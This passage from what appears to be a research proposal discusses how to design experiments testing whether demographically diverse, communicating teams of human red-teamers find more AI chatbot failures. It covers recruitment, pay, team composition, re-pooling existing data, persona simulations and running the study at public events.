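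Expertise may differ between groups because of how organisers recruit. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports interviews with 12 practitioners, all of whom found their methods inadequate for recruiting the groups they wanted. Six relied heavily on personal networks or previous users. If the Nigerian testers are all friends of one employee, they may share a profession and already know each other. The skills test would reveal some of this, but researchers should also ask testers whom they have worked with before.

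Pay can also produce a difference between connected and isolated members. A bonus for the team's total would give connected members a reason to help each other that isolated members don't have. Paying everyone the same hourly rate would avoid this, although some testers might then make less effort. *STAR* paid people for their time so that they had no incentive to rush.

Researchers also have to choose each team's mix. Blau's index is 0.375 for a team of three Singaporeans and one Nigerian, compared with 0.5 for two of each. The lone Nigerian might feel like a token and say less, so a study that used only three-to-one teams could find no benefit from connecting members even if more balanced teams would gain. Two of each is a better starting point, and three-to-one teams could form a separate condition if there are enough participants.

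### Cheaper designs

Researchers could start with existing data. *STAR* recorded its testers' demographics, and the testers worked separately, so anyone with access to each tester's results could group the testers into imaginary teams. They would first have to sort the failures into kinds. A computer would then repeatedly draw four testers from one demographic group and four from different groups, pool each set's confirmed failures, merge duplicates and compare the totals. The analysis would have to allow for differences between the testers' instructions.

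Re-pooling can produce many imaginary teams from a few testers. Ten Singaporeans and ten Nigerians can form 2,025 different four-person teams with two members from each group, but the results still come from 20 people, so the margin of error has to reflect the number of testers.

This method can estimate only the effect of diversity among isolated testers. If diverse sets clearly find more failures, that refutes "only when integrated" for that task without running the connected conditions. If they don't, the claim might still be false, because diversity might not help connected teams either. The data contain no conversations between testers, so re-pooling can't show what communication would have added or how much copying it would have caused.

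Few datasets are suitable even for this. The attacks that Ganguli and colleagues released aren't, because their demographic survey was anonymous.

Another inexpensive option is to simulate the testers by giving a language model different personas and letting some of them exchange messages. This would be a good way to find mistakes in the counting rules before paying 2,000 people, but it wouldn't test the claim about people, since all the personas would draw on the same model's knowledge. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool that supports human red-teamers with AI personas, but its user study had 11 practitioners and explored how they worked with the tool, not with each other.

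Automation could also reduce the panel's work. Li and colleagues used a language model to label sessions and obtained accurate labels for only a sample of them. They then needed 896 accurate labels on average, instead of 3,045, to show that the chance of meeting a new failure was below 10%, but the number of sessions they had to examine nearly tripled to 8,943. This suits a test in which expert labels cost much more than sessions. With human testers, the extra sessions could cost more than is saved on labels.

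Organisers of public events could run the experiment with their attendees. The online round of Singapore's challenge had 308 participants, enough for 77 teams of four. With events of that size, the full experiment with 504 teams would take seven events, while the version that uses each team twice would take two. Organisers would have to use the same chatbots, instructions and scoring each time, and assign people to teams at random within the limits of the design instead of letting them sit with friends.
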